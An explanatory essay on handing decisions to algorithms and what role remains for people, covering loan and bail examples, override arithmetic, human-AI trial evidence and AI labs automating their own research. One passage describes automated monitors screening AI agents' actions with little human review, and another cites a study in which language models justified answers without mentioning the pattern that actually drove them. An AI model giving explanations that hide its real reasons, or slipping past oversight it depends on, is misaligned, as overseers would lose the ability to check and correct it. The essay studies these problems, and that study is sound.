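# Delegating decisions to algorithms: what role is left for people

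## What it means to hand a decision to an algorithm, and what is being asked about human purpose

Delegating a decision to an algorithm means handing all or part of it to software while keeping some power to take it back. People who write about the subject use "algorithm" both for scoring rules that a clerk could work out by hand and for AI agents, which use a language model to plan and carry out a task over many steps. Banks use algorithms to approve loans, courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and delivery companies use them to tell drivers where to go next.

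Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, point out that whoever delegates a job also hands over some authority and has to settle who is responsible for the outcome. Delegating to an algorithm therefore raises questions that the automation of weaving, for example, did not raise in the same form. A loom took over work, while a program that approves loans also takes over part of the bank's say in who gets money.

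### The stages of a decision

A decision has roughly six stages: setting the aim, gathering information, listing the options, choosing among them, carrying out the choice and reviewing the result. Software can take over any one of them while people keep the rest. Suppose a self-employed plumber asks a bank for £10,000 to buy a van.

Long before a business owner applies for a loan, the bank's directors decide what the lending is for and how much loss they will accept. When she applies, the bank gathers information. A loan officer would ask to see her accounts and might hear about a large contract that starts in the spring. A program that pulls twelve months of bank statements will miss the contract, and every later stage will go ahead without it. The bank also has to list its options, which could include a smaller loan, a longer term or a loan with a guarantor. An officer who sees only "approve"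 and "refuse" on the screen still makes the choice, but whoever designed the screen has already made part of the decision by leaving out the other options.

The choice itself can be simple arithmetic. Say the bank earns £1,500 if the plumber repays and loses £8,000 if she defaults, and write *p* for the probability that she defaults. Lending pays on average when (1 − *p*) × 1,500 is greater than *p* × 8,000, so *p* must be below 1,500/9,500, or about 15.8%. If the software puts her risk at 18%, it refuses the loan. But if the directors had decided that each repaid loan to a local tradesperson was worth another £500 to them, the cut-off would be 2,000/10,000, or 20%, and the same software would approve her loan with the same risk estimate. The software makes the choice in both cases, but the directors' view of what counts as a gain determines the answer.

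Carrying out the choice means sending the money or the refusal letter, and banks automated most of that long ago. Review is difficult because the bank can see which of its borrowers defaulted, but not whether the people it turned away would have repaid. A program that is too strict with plumbers therefore produces very little evidence of its mistake. A person who hears appeals may catch some of these cases. A second program may also catch some, but then software would be doing the review as well.

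### Advice, decisions and orders

Software outputs can differ greatly in force. A *recommendation* is advice that a person may ignore. If the officer's screen shows "refuse", he can still lend. A *decision* takes effect without him, as when the program sends the refusal. A *command* is an instruction that a person is expected to obey. The program might instruct the officer to ring the plumber before three o'clock and get her signature, log whether he did, and lower his rating if he did not.

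An algorithm that issues commands to people reverses the usual picture of delegation, in which a person hands work to a machine. Tomašev and colleagues treat AI systems that delegate to humans as a separate case. Their present-day example is algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, pace, rate, discipline or dismiss workers, which is common in ride-hailing and logistics. An output labelled a recommendation can also function as a decision. If a bank makes its officers write a page of justification each time they depart from a recommendation, but asks for nothing when they follow it, they will treat most recommendations as binding.

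Engineers have ranked these arrangements for decades. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set out ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. At level 1 the person makes all the decisions. Over the next three levels the computer lists options, then suggests one, then selects one, but the operator can still do something else. At level 5 the computer acts if the operator approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the operator stops it in time. People now describe these arrangements as having a *human in the loop*. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first, and the levels differ mainly in how much the operator finds out afterwards. At level 10 the computer also decides whether to do the job at all.

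A single number describes a six-stage decision only crudely. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens improved on it in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000) by assigning separate levels of automation to four functions, which were gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. They left out setting the aim, presumably because a pilot or plant operator normally receives the aim from somebody else.

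AI companies now measure their own work on a newer scale developed by the research group Epoch AI. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is in the loop. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, at AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. An AL5 system would find the problem, work out a solution, test it and put it into use.

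### Taking a decision back

Delegating a decision differs from giving it up because the person who delegates can take it back. The ability to take it back has three parts, and a bank could lose any of them without noticing.

People have to know when they have handed a decision to an algorithm. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, looked at more than 30 employers and concluded in March 2026 that most organisations did not recognise when they were making decisions by software alone without the safeguards that the law requires. An employer that does not realise it is doing this has no reason to reconsider it.

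They also need enough skill to judge what the software does. A loan officer who assessed applications for twenty years can tell when a refusal looks wrong. Her successor, who has only ever read scores from a screen, may have the same right to object but know much less about when to use it. How well people can judge the software also depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues call a task verifiable when checking the result is easy and reliable, as with a mathematical proof. They place open-ended research at the other extreme, because checking it takes expensive human labour or a great deal of trust.

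The last part is the power to reverse, which includes both undoing a particular outcome and ending the arrangement. On undoing outcomes, Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending it, and want stricter limits on actions that nobody can undo. A bank may be unable to repair the harm to a plumber who lost her spring contract because she had no van, yet still be able to switch the program off tomorrow. The opposite also happens, as when a bank can easily correct any single refusal but has dismissed the staff it would need to go back to deciding by hand. Someone may have the formal power to stop a system, such as a red button on the wall, without anyone knowing when to use it or being able to manage afterwards.

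### Three claims about the human role

"Purpose" can mean what a tool is used for or the aims a person adopts for herself, and arguments about automation tend to confuse the two. When a program scores loans better than a loan officer does, the bank loses one of its uses for her, but what she lives for and whether she matters are separate questions. So someone who says that humans will keep a distinct role however good the software gets could mean that people will still be useful, that they will still have aims of their own, or that they will still matter.

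Someone who says people still have a role in a decision may mean that human involvement improves the outcome. This is an *instrumental role*. A taxi driver who knows the back streets gets her passengers to the station sooner than one who doesn't. Once satellite navigation finds the same route, her knowledge no longer improves the journey, and a passenger who only wants to catch a train loses nothing.

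They may mean that some things exist only if a person does them, which is a claim about a *constitutive role*. Suppose a man misses his sister's wedding and has an AI system write and send an apology that he never reads. She receives a well-written message, but her brother has not apologised, and better wording from a better program would not change that.

Or they may mean that people have worth whether or not they have any role. Philosophers call this *final value*, the value something has for its own sake. A grandfather with advanced dementia makes no decisions for his family and does nothing useful for them. People who still think his comfort matters, and not only because it consoles his relatives, credit him with final value.

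Each claim can be true where another is false. The brother's own apology may be clumsier than the machine's, in which case he has a constitutive role but no instrumental advantage. A pharmacist who catches dosage errors that software misses has an instrumental advantage but no constitutive role, because a correct dose would be just as correct if a program had checked it. The taxi driver keeps her final value when her knowledge of the streets stops being useful. Conversely, people can be useful and have their final value denied. Slaveholders denied that the people they enslaved mattered for their own sake, even though they depended on those people's skill.

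A trial can refute the claim that doctors improve diagnosis by showing that software diagnoses illness more accurately than they do. It doesn't settle whether a patient is owed a human being who takes responsibility for telling her the result, and it has no bearing on the worth of doctors. Anyone who concludes that people no longer matter because they are no longer needed is assuming that worth depends on use, and has to defend that assumption.

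### A short history of the worry

The worry is older than the computer. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. He applied the theory of evolution to machinery, which was improving much faster than any animal, and predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, well cared for but subordinate. Half in jest, he called for the destruction of every machine. He added that if people found they could not do without machines, this only proved that their servitude had already begun.

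Butler developed the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country whose inhabitants have done what the letter proposed. A professor persuades them that machines will supplant humanity, and they destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years. Another Erewhonian argues that machines are merely limbs that people keep outside their bodies, so a spade extends a man's forearm and is not his rival. Both positions survive in present-day arguments. People who call AI a tool share the second view, and the professor's question of whether people could still take the machines away is about whether delegation can be revoked.

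Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), moved the worry from machines to organisations. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) he protested against giving people work that uses almost none of their abilities. He wrote that chaining a man to an oar degrades him and that giving him only repetitive factory tasks degrades him nearly as much. Wiener thought that an army or a corporation made up entirely of people could still be a machine in the relevant sense, because it used them as cogs and not as responsible beings. His complaint therefore applies even when the people are extremely useful, as cogs are.

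In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's sentences back into questions. It disturbed him that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists saw it as the beginning of automated therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he granted, at least for the sake of argument, that computers might one day reach the verdicts of judges and psychiatrists, but he held that people still ought not to give them such tasks. He tied this view to a distinction between deciding and choosing. Most critics of AI in his day argued about what computers could not do, whereas his objection applies however much the technology improves. He must therefore explain what is wrong with giving a computer such a task even when it gets the answer right.

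The best-known recent version comes from the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari. In *Homo Deus* (English edition 2016), he argues that modern states extended schooling, health care and political rights to the masses partly because they needed millions of soldiers and factory workers. He thinks algorithms and robots can take over the fighting and the work, which require intelligence but not consciousness. People may then lose their economic and military usefulness, and the economic and political system may stop valuing them much. This is a prediction about what institutions will value, so someone who is sure that every human being is valuable for their own sake can accept it and be more alarmed by it, because people would matter as much as ever while those in power had fewer reasons to treat them that way.

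### How far delegation had gone by late 2026

Some of the most detailed figures come from companies that build AI, which have been delegating parts of their own research to it. In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Over the preceding six months, people had still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal part of the agents' output. OpenAI stated that people "still set our research priorities", choose which ideas and findings to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, stop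 or release a system.

Eleven days later its rival Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is the AL4 level, which the company describes as Claude completing most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" under human supervision (ABC News, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, 2026). More than 90% of the work had reached AL3 or above, Mint reported, and none of the work that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

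In the terms of the loan example, the software had taken over much of the gathering, choosing and carrying out, while people kept the aim and at least some of the review. Review was under strain. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, and an automatic monitor screened each action before it was carried out. That month it analysed more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these a week went to a person, according to Mint. Fifty may be enough if the filters work well, but the reviewers depend on software to know what else there was to read, so people have also handed over part of the knowledge they need to take decisions back.

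Human attention had also become scarce. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to give instructions, feedback or approval. The share of interactive sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. One can read the waiting time as proof that people are still needed, though a manager could equally see it as a list of delays to remove.

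Most of these numbers are the companies' own. On 5 November, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published the results of an eleven-week outside investigation at Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before and attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI, though it warned that this share was uncertain. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's caution that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training a model. Human researchers remained in control and used AI mostly as an assistant, though METR saw "some signs" of a larger autonomous role soon, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because METR's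 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the investigators found most informative.

Anthropic and OpenAI agree that people still set the direction. It is less clear why people should, and the companies' documents point to different reasons. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares Claude's progress with an employee's career. A beginner carries out a task that someone else specified, a more experienced worker receives a goal and designs the approach, and the most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. On that picture, setting priorities is the most advanced skill, and people keep the role only because they are better at it, until software catches up. OpenAI wrote that whether and how to proceed towards AI that improves itself must depend on preserving human control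 and on "informed democratic choices". A more skilled machine would not meet that condition, which concerns who makes the decision.

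## Usefulness: whether people still make automated decisions better

Most people who want a human in the loop give a practical reason. They expect a doctor to catch the software's mistakes, or a loan officer to learn about a contract that doesn't appear in the applicant's bank statements. Researchers can test whether people improve decisions by counting right and wrong answers, and psychologists began doing so long before AI could diagnose patients.

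### Formulas against experts

In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared two ways of making a forecast from facts about a person, such as test scores or a criminal record. An expert can weigh the facts in his head, or a clerk can put them into a formula. Meehl found about twenty studies comparing the two methods, on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the expert.

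Nearly half a century later, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 such studies of human health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. Many of the rest were close to ties, but even a tie weakens the case for paying an expert, because a formula costs much less.

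Formulas do well partly because they are consistent. They always produce the same forecast from the same facts, whereas a tired parole officer may judge the same case differently the second time. Experts also tend to give too much weight to striking details, and they often don't find out whether their forecasts came true.

Meehl also supplied the best-known argument for overriding a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday because he nearly always does. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg that morning should ignore the prediction. Meehl accepted this, but he worried that experts would too often think they had found such an exception. A person who can override a formula needs to be very good at recognising real exceptions.

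### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose software answers a yes-or-no question in 1,000 cases and gets 900 right. A reviewer reverses 100 of its answers, 30 of which were wrong. She corrects those 30 but makes the other 70 wrong, so the number of correct answers falls from 900 to 860.

Of the answers she overrode, 30% were wrong, compared with 10% of all answers, so she found errors at three times the rate of someone picking cases at random. But overriding improves accuracy only if more than half of the overridden answers were wrong. If she overrides *k* answers and a fraction *q* of them were wrong, the number of correct answers changes by *kq* − *k*(1 − *q*), or *k*(2*q* − 1), which is positive only when *q* is greater than one half.

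That becomes harder as the software improves. If the software errs in a fraction *e* of cases, the reviewer must be more than (1 − *e*)/*e* times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. That means more than nine times as likely at an error rate of 10%, and more than 99 times at 1%. The reviewer in the example overrode 30% of the wrong answers and about 8% of the right ones, a ratio of just under four. A reviewer whose skill stays the same can therefore improve the results of one version of the software and worsen those of the next.

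Unequal costs move the threshold. If reversing a wrong answer saves *B* and reversing a right one costs *C*, overriding is worthwhile when *q* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). The bank in the earlier example earns £1,500 from a borrower who repays and loses £8,000 on one who defaults. An officer who turns approvals into refusals therefore helps the bank if more than 15.8% of those borrowers would have defaulted, while an officer who turns refusals into loans helps only if more than 84.2% of those borrowers repay.

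If all 100 of the reviewer's overrides turned approvals into refusals, she would save the bank £240,000 in losses and cost it £105,000 in profit. The bank would be £135,000 better off even though its accuracy had fallen to 86%. If they all turned refusals into loans, the bank would earn £45,000 and lose £560,000. Counting correct answers can therefore undervalue a cautious reviewer. But if her only advantage is that she takes costs into account, the bank can get the same benefit by changing the software's cut-off.

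### What happens when people override

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), at Asan Medical Center in Seoul, came close to running the reviewer's experiment in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*. They asked 13 doctors to diagnose 100 images of eardrums, first alone and three months later with the software's answer shown. The one-half rule is slightly too lenient here because the doctors chose among three diagnoses and could replace one wrong answer with another. In 104 readings, a doctor whose first diagnosis had differed from the software's rejected its answer. The final diagnosis was right in 33 of these readings (32%). Professors were right in 42% of their rejections and junior residents in 17%.

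All three groups still benefited from the software. The junior residents' accuracy rose from 54.4% to 86.6%, and the senior residents reached 93.8%, the best result of any group, but the software alone scored 95%. The test may have overstated the software's accuracy, because the two specialists who labelled the test images had also labelled the images used to train it, and they dropped every image on which they disagreed. The doctors also saw only a still picture and could not question the patient.

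Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in an American city where an algorithm gave judges a risk score and a recommendation on release. Judges also meet defendants and read reports about them. The data run from October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness.

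Some people can recognise when an unusual fact about a case makes an algorithm's prediction unreliable. A court that wanted to let only judges with this skill override the algorithm would first have to identify them, which is difficult because nobody observes what a detained defendant would have done if released. A bank has the same problem with the loan applicants it rejects, because it can't observe whether they would have repaid.

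### People and AI together

Overriding is only one way of combining a person with software. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Results are reported as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

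On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). When people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination did better than either (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding people made its results worse (*g* = −0.54).

One experiment in the collection used the same design for two tasks and found that people and AI together did worse than the AI alone on one, but better than either alone on the other. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the better people are at a task, the better they are at judging when to trust the software. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person received the AI's input and made the final decision.

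The kind of task mattered too. Combining people and AI lowered performance on tasks that involved choosing from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). For tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, the estimated effect was positive (*g* = 0.19), but it was based on only 34 comparisons and could have been due to chance.

Most of those experiments predate the wide use of large language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis* (2026) repeats the review for generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also included the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35). Results varied widely between experiments, and combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. AI agents found, read and coded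 the papers, and the three researchers checked samples of 30 at each stage, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The general pattern is more credible because it agrees with their earlier, conventionally produced review.

### Trials in medicine

Medicine has the best evidence on whether experts improve on software. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, well above the physicians who had access to it.

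A better way of working together narrowed the gap between assisted clinicians and the AI alone. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI each assessed a case independently, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% with ordinary reference material. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either assisted group. Clinicians may still be worth having for other reasons, but this trial did not show that they made diagnoses more accurate than the AI's alone.

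Doctors have more room to contribute when choosing a treatment, because a plan has to suit the patient's circumstances. Goh's group also tested 92 physicians on managing patients. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. But *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that the physicians with GPT-4 did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

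The largest success came in breast screening. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read each scan, and it cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI. The trial had no group in which the AI read alone, so it could not show what the radiologists added, though people often cite this kind of result as proof that humans and AI work best together. Sánchez also describes a 900-person trial of a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist reading the images. The system correctly identified 87.2% of people with the disease and 90.7% of those without it, which met the targets agreed with the American regulator.

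### Trusting at the wrong times

People do badly with good advice partly because they reject it for the wrong reasons. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named one cause in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their experiments, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts, including some poor ones, became less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. Someone who rejects a program after seeing it make a mistake then overrides many correct answers.

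People do not always distrust algorithms, though. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people followed the same advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings are consistent if people start out trusting software and lose that trust once they see it fail, but neither reaction helps them judge whether a particular answer is correct.

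The opposite mistake is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a program's output instead of looking and thinking for oneself. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians by Jabbour and colleagues, in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Images explaining the AI's answers did not significantly protect the clinicians from this effect. Relying on a program may also erode the skill a person needs to disagree with it.

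Some deference is a response to incentives. The economist Alex Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. She suggests that judges have less to fear from a bad outcome if they followed a recommendation. Judges might therefore follow the algorithm even if they thought its recommendations were no better than their own judgment.

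Better feedback might reduce both kinds of mistake. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that in most of the experiments, people never learned whether their answers were right. Combined results were somewhat better in the experiments that gave this feedback. Explanations were associated with gains when people also received feedback and with losses when they did not. This tentative evidence suggests that laboratory experiments understate what people could do with practice. Judges and loan officers rarely learn whether they were right about the people they detain or refuse.

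### What people might still add

One argument for human review is that people know things the software does not. Riccardo Fogliato, Maria De-Arteaga and Alexandra Chouldechova, in work listed by The Talking Machines, were able to test this when a glitch caused a tool for screening calls about child abuse to show call workers wrong risk scores. The workers' decisions generally moved closer to the tool's assessments after it was introduced, but they were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong. They had other information about the family and could notice when a score did not fit.

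Doctors also have knowledge of this kind. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) cites work in which clinicians produced more practical and cost-effective plans than a conversational AI did. In its own study, nine physicians raised their adherence to guidelines from 50.5% to 70.0% after reading an AI's recommendations, but they often followed only some of them.

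Private knowledge is a good reason to involve a person, but perhaps not to give her the final say. The loan officer who hears about the plumber's spring contract could add it to the application and let the software reassess the risk. Meehl's formulas had no input for a broken leg, but a language model can read a note about one. The officer would then supply information rather than make the decision. Her judgement is still valuable when she cannot put what she has noticed into words, or would not think to mention it.

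Another reply is that software may usually decide better, but people should be there to catch its rare failures. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 physicians and final-year medical students, who classified 40 recordings of heartbeats as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the software had scored 96% in validation. They set its actual accuracy at 90% for the first ten recordings, then lowered it to 60%, 50% and zero over the next three sets of ten.

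The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. They still judged many cases correctly when the program was always wrong, but they did worse than participants who judged the same recordings without its advice. Only 12.5% mentioned unprompted that the program had become less reliable. Half the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the program's, which is often recommended to keep people alert, but this did not help overall. The experiment was short and tested one small part of a doctor's work, so its results may not hold on a ward.

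When the software worked well, human review lowered accuracy by about 8.5 percentage points, and when it failed completely, review raised accuracy by about 58. As a rough estimate, if those were the only two conditions and all errors were equally serious, review would do more good than harm only if the software failed completely more than about 13% of the time. A hospital would do better to notice the failure and switch the software off. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to do this than a busy doctor, because they can track results across many patients. People could help with that monitoring even if they no longer checked each diagnosis.

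When lenders all use the same software, they can all refuse the same good borrowers. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 10% of good borrowers. If their mistakes are independent, only one good borrower in 1,000 is refused by all three. If they use the same program, 100 in 1,000 are, even though each bank is as accurate as before. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) discuss this danger as *algorithmic monoculture* in *The social consequences of AI delegation*. Human loan officers can reduce it because they make different mistakes from one another, but they lose that advantage if they all read the same score before deciding. Using three different programs could also provide variety.

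### Chess

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. The following year Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which each player could consult a computer during the game. Such human-computer pairs became known as *centaurs*. The computer reliably calculated sequences of moves, while the person made long-term plans and judged which sequences deserved attention.

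In 2005 an online chess tournament was open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machines could matter more than either chess talent or computing power. Commentators took up the "centaur", a team of people and computers, as a model for how people would work with AI.

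As chess programs kept improving, human help lost its value. A grandmaster who overrules a leading program's move now nearly always makes the position worse. At the top of correspondence chess, where the rules allow players to use programs, almost every game is a draw, so the player has little chance to make a difference. The amateurs' method made sense in 2005 because programs still made enough errors for a careful person to find them.

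Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is a poor guide to when people will stop improving automated decisions in other work. A doctor has to find out what is wrong from a patient who may be confused or embarrassed, and a business plan has no final score. But chess does show that a measured human contribution can be large and depend on real skill, and still disappear.

### Whether comparative advantage keeps people useful

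Economists argue that people could remain useful even if software became better than them at everything. Their argument rests on David Ricardo's 1817 principle of *comparative advantage*, which explains why two countries can gain from trade even when one makes every product more efficiently. The gain depends on what each country gives up by making one product instead of another. In 2024, the economist Noah Smith applied the principle to AI, arguing that people could keep well-paid jobs as long as computing power remained limited.

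Suppose a bank can use an hour of computing time for either 100 loan assessments or 20 customer calls, and an hour of an employee's time for either 2 assessments or 4 calls. The software is faster at both. But in the time it takes to handle one call, the software could complete five assessments, while the employee could complete only half of one. If she spends an hour on calls, she frees 12 minutes of computing time, enough for 20 assessments. The bank therefore gains by employing her, even though its software could do her job five times as fast.

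The same example shows how low her wage could fall. If computing time costs £10 an hour, the bank will pay at most £2 for an hour of her work, because that is the cost of the 12 minutes of computing that would replace it. Pascual Restrepo reached a similar result in a 2025 model of an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. In the model, wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to reproduce what a person does, and labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero. People would still have jobs, but the principle does not guarantee that the jobs would pay enough to live on. Smith's more hopeful conclusion depends on computing power staying scarce relative to everything people want from it, and therefore expensive.

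The principle also doesn't give workers a say in decisions. The woman who answers the bank's calls is useful because her time costs less than the computer's, but that is no reason to consult her about who should get a loan. She could be well paid and still take her instructions from the program.

### Why a role based on usefulness is temporary

The evidence supports using people to improve the results of automated decisions when they decide better than the software, have information it lacks, or can take over a part of the task that it does poorly. Many decisions meet one of these conditions, and some may do so for decades. But any of these advantages, such as a taxi driver's knowledge of the back streets, can disappear when the software changes.

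Comparing people with software also requires a standard of success, and in every one of these experiments people had set it in advance. Grove's formulas and Goh's physicians were judged against answers that someone else had defined as correct. The bank's directors helped set the standard themselves when they put an extra value on lending to local tradespeople. They could use a more accurate forecast of who will repay to estimate what that preference would cost, but they would still have to decide whether to have it.

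## Agency: choosing aims and acting on one's own judgement

A common view is that machines can find the means, leaving people to choose the ends. OpenAI, for example, wrote that people still set its research priorities. In the loan example, the program would estimate who will repay, and the directors would decide whether local tradespeople deserve extra help.

One possible role for people is to exercise *agency*, the ability to choose their own aims and act on their own judgement in pursuing them. Agency differs from usefulness because a person can exercise it badly. Someone who picks a career that makes her miserable has still chosen it herself. But people keep this role only if they can delegate decisions about how to pursue their aims without also delegating the choice of aims, and only if they continue to choose their aims when software offers to do that too.

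### Deciding and choosing

Weizenbaum defended a limit of this kind by distinguishing deciding from choosing. According to Just Tech's summary of his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, deciding is a computation that someone could eventually program, whereas choosing is the product of judgement, which includes emotions and other non-mathematical factors. For example, a court program could decide that sentencing guidelines recommend two years for a theft, but a judge who settles on mercy after hearing why the thief needed the money is making a choice.

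Weizenbaum, quoted in Berry's *The Limits of Computation* (2023), objected even to correct verdicts because computers reach them on "bases no human being should be willing to accept". He compared computers to very sophisticated coin-flippers. If a judge tossed a coin and it happened to produce the right sentence, the defendant would still have a complaint, because the outcome had nothing to do with him.

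The philosopher James Moor thought this kind of argument settled too much in advance. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), he used the example of Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions and adjusted its scoring with experience. The program considered options and selected one after evaluating them, which is what people ordinarily mean by making a decision. How well a computer decides is then a matter for evidence. Unlike a coin toss, a program might reliably produce good decisions and, where necessary, good justifications for them. If it did, Moor did not think it mattered much whether it worked in the same way as a person.

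Justifications matter most when people cannot judge decisions by counting successes. If a gambler keeps picking winning horses, nobody needs to hear his reasons. A professor's grades are harder to call correct or incorrect, so a colleague who wants to check them asks why an essay got a B. Moor thought computers could justify their decisions in this way too. MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended antibiotics, could explain how it had reached a conclusion, and in an early evaluation experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

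Moor's reply works against anyone who claims to know that computers cannot judge well. It is less effective where people disagree about what a decision is for. The experts who assessed MYCIN all wanted the patient to recover. But two judges may disagree about a thief's sentence because one wants to deter other thieves and the other wants this one to reform. A program's record can't settle their disagreement, because they would need to agree on the purpose of the sentence before they could score the record.

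### Keeping machines to descriptions

In *Meaningful human control over opaque machines* (2020), the philosopher Scott Robbins proposes a rule for deciding which outputs to accept from software. He imagines a system that labels people in camera images. It could describe a man as "loitering" and "solitary". It could also call him "suspicious", a *thick* evaluative term, which combines description with judgement, or "bad", a *thin* evaluative term, which expresses judgement with almost no description.

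Robbins would let a system describe a man but not label him suspicious. If it reports that he is alone, a guard can check this and decide for herself whether he is suspicious. If it labels him suspicious, it has also settled which facts count against a person, and the guard may never learn that the label was based on his skin colour. Robbins considers losing control over what counts as a reason for suspicion worse than losing control over one decision.

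*What machines shouldn't do* (2025) gives four reasons why machines should not evaluate things. Nobody can measure how effective a machine is at evaluating. Machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires. A machine that evaluated things could change people's values. And people judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, which present-day AI cannot supply.

The first reason would apply equally to a professor's grading, which nobody can measure against an answer key. Yet universities check that grading by having a second examiner mark the same essays. The last reason has weakened, because a language model will readily list considerations for and against almost anything, but those may not be the considerations that produced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions in which the right answer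 was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions and justified their choices without mentioning the pattern. People also invent reasons after the fact, so this finding justifies caution about machine evaluations, but perhaps not a ban.

Descriptions are also difficult to separate from evaluations. "Loitering" means hanging about without a good reason, so the word contains a judgement. Even a system restricted to neutral words affects what the guard thinks by reporting some facts and leaving out others. If it reports every man who stands alone and never reports a car that parks across a fire exit, she will spend her shift worrying about solitary men. Robbins's rule therefore protects her judgement only if people also choose what the system looks for.

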